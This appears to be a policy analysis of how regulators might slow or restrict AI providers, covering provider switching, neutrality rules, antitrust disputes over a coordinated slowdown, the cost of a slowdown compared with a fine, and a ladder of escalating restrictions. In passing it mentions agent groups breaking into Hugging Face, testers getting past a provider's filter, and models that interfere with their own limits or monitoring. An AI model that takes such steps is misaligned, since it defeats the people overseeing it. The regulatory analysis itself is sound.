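| Nvidia's mining limiter | Ethereum mining on gaming cards | Keeping cards for gamers | Miners | Chip, firmware and driver checked one another | New mining software | Unknown | Nvidia removed it after Ethereum stopped using mining |

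In nearly every case, people got around the limit by using something it did not cover, such as another account, exchange, network or model. An authority should therefore work out what the company and its customers will do instead before it decides what to limit. The things that are easiest to count, such as Wells Fargo's total assets, are often poor measures of harm.

Limits on existing users mostly hurt people who had broken no rule. Growth caps shifted more of the burden to the company and its investors, who are better placed to demand repairs, but did less about harm from existing customers.

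How long a restriction lasted depended a lot on how precisely the required repair could be described. Anthropic, whose restriction lasted 19 days, had to block one known technique that testers could try for themselves, while Wells Fargo, which was restricted for seven years, had to show that it was well managed. Politics also mattered, so the repairs account for only part of the difference.

Delay hardly ever worked alone. Twitter also faced a block, and both banks also faced fines and close supervision, so these cases cannot show that a slowdown would make an AI provider obey if the provider faced no harsher penalty.

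### Who gains when one provider slows down

Hardly anyone has measured where customers go when a regulator slows a company, but AI customers can clearly switch providers. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) cites estimates by the investment firm Menlo Ventures of business spending on access to models. OpenAI's share fell from half at the end of 2023 to 27 percent in 2025, when Anthropic had 40 percent, Google 21 percent and Meta 8 percent. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, but the shift is too large to dismiss, and it happened without any government order.

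Rivals can only take customers they have the chips to serve. If an order cut output by a tenth at a provider with 40 percent of the market, the others would have to produce almost 7 percent more to make up the difference. If the provider had 8 percent, they would have to produce less than 1 percent more. These are shares of spending, so they are only a rough guide to output, but an order against the market leader would probably leave more customers waiting.

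The suspension of Fable 5 had only a small measured effect on Anthropic's share of traffic at OpenRouter, but it seems to have had a larger effect on businesses' plans. 李 (2026), in *Anthropic Fable 5 的72小时后禁封，彻底引爆了开源AI？*, reports that shares linked to Chinese open-source AI labs rose sharply the following Monday, as investors bet on models that companies can run themselves. Yash Patel, head of Applied Compute, said his company had heard more interest in the past month than in the whole previous year. It builds custom models for businesses, so he had a reason to stress the danger of relying on one provider. 李 also notes that rising prices were already pushing companies towards cheaper models, and Shen (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine*, describes an opening for Chinese rivals rather than a measured loss of customers.

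Users' ability to switch providers matters for safety as well as for competition. Suppose a limit removes 10 percent of the dangerous requests to one provider, but 60 percent of those requests go to a rival that answers them equally well. The total number of dangerous requests answered then falls by only 4 percent of the first provider's original volume. If no other model can help, it falls by the full 10 percent. An authority should test the main alternatives, including open-weight models, before it restricts a model.

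A restriction that frightens many businesses into running downloaded models could also weaken the next one, because it would not reach them.

### Providers that compete with their own customers

AI providers sell model access to companies that build products on those models, and increasingly sell competing products themselves. Ramzanali and Rajan warn that a provider could cut off such a customer's access or, less visibly, throttle it.

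Their main example is Windsurf, a company that makes software for programming with AI and relied heavily on Anthropic's Claude models. In May 2025 the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for $3 billion. Less than a month later, Anthropic gave Windsurf five days' notice that it would lose access to some Claude models. Some users left for competitors. A spokesperson for Anthropic said the company was giving priority to lasting partnerships, and its co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Anthropic was also selling its own programming assistant, Claude Code. OpenAI never completed the purchase.

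The episode shows that providers do cut off customers for competitive reasons, but it is not evidence of secret throttling. Ramzanali and Rajan present such throttling as a possibility, not as something they have caught an AI developer doing. Their closest evidence concerns the cloud companies that supply AI developers with computing power. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) found that a large cloud company had given a startup lower priority for scarce chips to serve an AI developer it had partnered with.

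Ramzanali and Rajan propose a neutrality law that would bar providers from unreasonably discriminating between similar customers on price, access, speed, latency or rate limits. Providers would also have to publish their rules on who gets priority. They could still charge more for faster service, meet their legal obligations, act against fraud and respond to security incidents.

Such a rule would be useful during an imposed slowdown, because a provider ordered to cut its total output has to decide whose requests to refuse. If its own products use 30 percent of its capacity and it spares them from a 10 percent cut in the total, outside developers lose about 14 percent of the capacity they had.

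The draft law might not prevent this. It covers customers that the provider owns or operates, but a provider could argue that its own chatbot is a product, not a customer. The exception for security incidents is also broad enough that a provider could use it to hide a commercial motive. Lawyers could dispute whether a company that a rival is about to buy is similar to other customers, although Ramzanali and Rajan think their rule would have protected Windsurf. Without waiting for Congress to settle these questions, an authority could require in each order that the provider cut service to its own products by at least the same proportion as service to everyone else.

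### The dispute over a coordinated slowdown

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down. He wanted companies to improve their models more slowly, which is different from slowing a service that is already running but raises the same question of who gains. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, reports that Amodei worried about groups of agents like those that broke into Hugging Face, and thought such a group could take over the internet within six to twelve months. Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic and publish their findings.

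Competitors that agree to limit what they produce risk breaking antitrust law. Amodei therefore asked the US government to mediate, or at least to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that companies could begin without waiting for an exemption. OpenAI nevertheless asked members of Congress whether a coordinated slowdown would be legal, according to *OpenAI Says AI Safety Coordination Could Collide With Antitrust Law* (Abdullahi, 2026).

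Customers sued within a week. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Huamani, 2026) reports that four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini argue that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement when they publicly endorsed Amodei's proposal on the day it appeared. The subscribers say the agreement reduces the value of what they pay for. They do not object to the companies asking for regulation or for an exemption. Statements of support on social media are not obviously an agreement, and a court would have to decide whether the companies committed themselves to anything.

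Officials were mostly hostile to an exemption. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports his personal opinion that the regulations would keep new competitors out while the exemption let existing companies cooperate. In October, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* described the same objection using the business term for a barrier that protects a company from competitors. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, also ruled out an exemption.

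The objection can apply even to a chief executive who sincerely fears a disaster, since that person may still propose rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, go further and call the request a ruse, though they too suggest a structure for safety talks. But the objection is much weaker against a narrow permission to discuss test results than against permission to agree on release dates. Amodei's published request was for the narrow permission, while Law360 describes the companies as seeking a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

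The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most of the antitrust experts who answered the business lobby's question opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. The respondents were unnamed, so it is hard to tell how representative they were. The Justice Department can already issue a business review letter, which tells companies whether it would challenge a plan they describe. Miller likewise argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room to work together than the debate suggests.

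One of the Chamber's respondents raised a legal problem that guidance may not solve. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that competitive bidding would make buildings less safe. The respondent thinks this ruling may stop agencies and courts from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition. If so, companies could share information about dangers but would take a real legal risk by agreeing to slow down together, even for good reasons.

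European officials also had doubts. The EU's top antitrust enforcer said that competition reduces AI risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. This is plausible where customers can choose a safer product, but less so where companies cut testing short to release a model before a rival.

### One company, every company or a private agreement

The moat-digging objection applies differently depending on who decides to slow down and who has to.

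When an authority restrains one company, its rivals gain, so they have an incentive to report its faults and perhaps exaggerate them. Amazon, which invests in Anthropic but also sells its own models, helped start the events that led to the suspension of Fable 5. An authority should accept evidence from a competitor but repeat the test itself. It should also check whether rival models have the same fault, because if they do, the danger may continue when customers switch.

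A rule that applies to every company removes the incentive to switch providers within the country, but it can protect companies that are already large. If every provider may grow by 10 percent a year, one with 40 percent of the market can add 4 percentage points, one with 8 percent can add 0.8, and a new company with no customers can never start. The rule would need a minimum allowance below which any company can grow freely.

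A limit on the whole industry's output may raise its profits. Suppose providers together sell 100 units a day at $1 each, and each unit costs 50 cents to produce, so their daily profit is $50. If a rule limits them to 90 units and customers bid the price up to $1.15, they take in $103.50 and spend $45, and their profit rises to $58.50. A government might accept this in an emergency, but it makes no sense as a punishment.

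A private agreement can produce the same higher prices even though no public body has decided that the limit is necessary. Nobody outside the agreement could insist on exemptions, an end date or a right of appeal. Members might also abandon it as soon as one suspected another of cheating. A company that obeys a government order, by contrast, is not making an agreement with its rivals, so it normally needs no antitrust exemption.

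Some rules can reduce risk without setting a common pace. As Constantin points out, since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required providers of the most capable models to test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. A company that does this work quickly can still release its model before its rivals. Such rules preserve more competition than a fixed speed limit, but they do not guarantee that the industry will slow down enough.

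### What an 80-day slowdown would cost

To see how a slowdown compares with a fine, take a provider that earns $10 million a day in sales. A limit costs it 10 percent of those sales, or $1 million a day. Half of the lost revenue would have been profit, and the rest would have gone on chips, electricity and other costs that the provider now avoids. It therefore loses $0.5 million a day, and a penalty of $40 million takes

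$40 million ÷ $0.5 million a day = 80 days.

That calculation leaves out the customers. If the $1 million of service they can no longer buy each day was worth $1.5 million to them, they lose $0.5 million a day. If the limit also makes the remaining $9 million of service worth 5 percent less to customers, they lose another $0.45 million a day. Over 80 days, customers would lose $76 million and the provider would lose $40 million. Customers would lose less if they found a good substitute, but some of the provider's lost profit would then go to a rival.

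The calculation also assumes that every lost customer comes back on day 81. The next table shows the provider's lost profit if some of the lost sales go elsewhere for another year.

| Share of lost sales that does not return | Profit lost in 80 days | Profit lost in the next year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $40 million | $0 | $40 million |
| One fifth | $40 million | $36.5 million | $76.5 million |
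| Half | $40 million | $91.25 million | $131.25 million |

A regulator might aim for a $40 million penalty and impose one three times as large. The penalty can also be smaller than intended, because a provider that chooses which requests to refuse will refuse the least profitable ones. A 10 percent cut in output may then cost it much less than 10 percent of sales.

A plain fine of $40 million avoids nearly all of this. The provider loses exactly that amount, customers keep their service, and the public gets the money. Legal limits would normally allow a fine of this size. This provider earns $3.65 billion a year, so the EU's ceiling of 3 percent would allow a fine of about $110 million. Both the fine and the slowdown would have to satisfy Becker's condition.

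The slowdown is worth the extra cost to customers only if it reduces harm or puts daily pressure on a company that would pay a fine and change nothing. Even then, the regulator should measure the benefit by the harm avoided, not by the provider's lost profit. If the limit prevents little harm, customers bear a $76 million cost that another punishment could have avoided.

### A sample ladder for the same provider

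Suppose testers discover that people can get past the provider's filter and use its model to attack other companies' software. In the ladder below, the restrictions serve as a safety brake, and any fine for breaking the law would follow separately. The numbers are illustrative, and a real authority would have to adjust them to the danger.

| Step | Trigger | Check | Critical users | Expiry | Appeal |
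|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | More than 10 of 1,000 known bypasses work | The authority repeats the test | Unaffected | 14 days to make the repair | Written reply |
| Reporting | The repair fails or is late | Weekly figures on flagged requests, plus a random sample of cases | Unaffected; the provider removes names | 60 days | Review by an official who did not issue the order |
| Cap on new accounts | Staff cannot keep up with suspicious new accounts | Monthly count, including accounts at cloud companies that resell the model | Hospitals, emergency services and vetted security teams can still join | 60 days, or when the backlog is gone | Review within ten days, then court |
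| Limit on the risky function | Evidence that people are using the bypass | Inspectors send requests from ordinary accounts | Vetted defenders keep a higher limit | 30 days, or when the repair passes the test | Review within five days, then court |
| Service-wide limit | Harm depends on volume and nobody can confine it to one function | Total output across all products and cloud partners | A reserved share of capacity | 14 days | Review within three days, then court |
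| Suspension | Grave harm that no lower step can contain | Test requests must fail | An older model or another provider | 7 days | Court hearing within two days |

The cap on new accounts and every harsher restriction should take effect at once and stay in force during an appeal. This is hard on a provider that turns out to be right, so the deadlines get shorter as the restrictions get harsher. Each order should lapse on its expiry date unless the authority publishes new reasons for renewing it, so that nobody has to prove that an old emergency is over.

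The costs rise steeply for the most severe steps. If work on software security brings in 2 percent of the provider's sales, stopping all of it would cost about $0.1 million a day in profit, or $3 million over 30 days. A service-wide limit that reduces sales by a tenth would cost $7 million over 14 days. On the same assumptions, suspension would cost $5 million a day, ten times as much as the service-wide limit. This difference is the best reason to have the limit available.

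The authority can skip steps or change their order. A cap on new accounts is pointless if the attackers are long-standing customers, and a limit on one function may be milder than a cap if few people use that function. If there is already evidence of misuse, the authority should start by limiting the risky function instead of sending a notice and waiting two weeks.

Hospitals and emergency services should be on the list of exempt users before anything goes wrong. The provider should also watch exempt accounts more closely than others, because an attacker would want a stolen account that keeps full speed during a slowdown.

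### When to go straight to suspension

An authority should skip the lower steps when a single answer could do grave harm and the provider cannot reliably block that kind of answer.

It should also suspend a model that has interfered with its own limits or monitoring, because the provider can no longer assume that a weaker restriction will hold. The order then has to cover the provider's internal copies as well as the public service.

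If a provider refuses to apply a lower limit, or cannot show that it has applied one, the authority has little choice. But the authority should distinguish refusal from technical difficulty. A small company that needs six hours to build a limit may deserve that time if waiting is safe enough.

Even a serious danger does not always justify suspension. If people can get the same dangerous help from a model they have already downloaded, suspending one provider's service may protect almost nobody while cutting off everyone who uses it for ordinary work.
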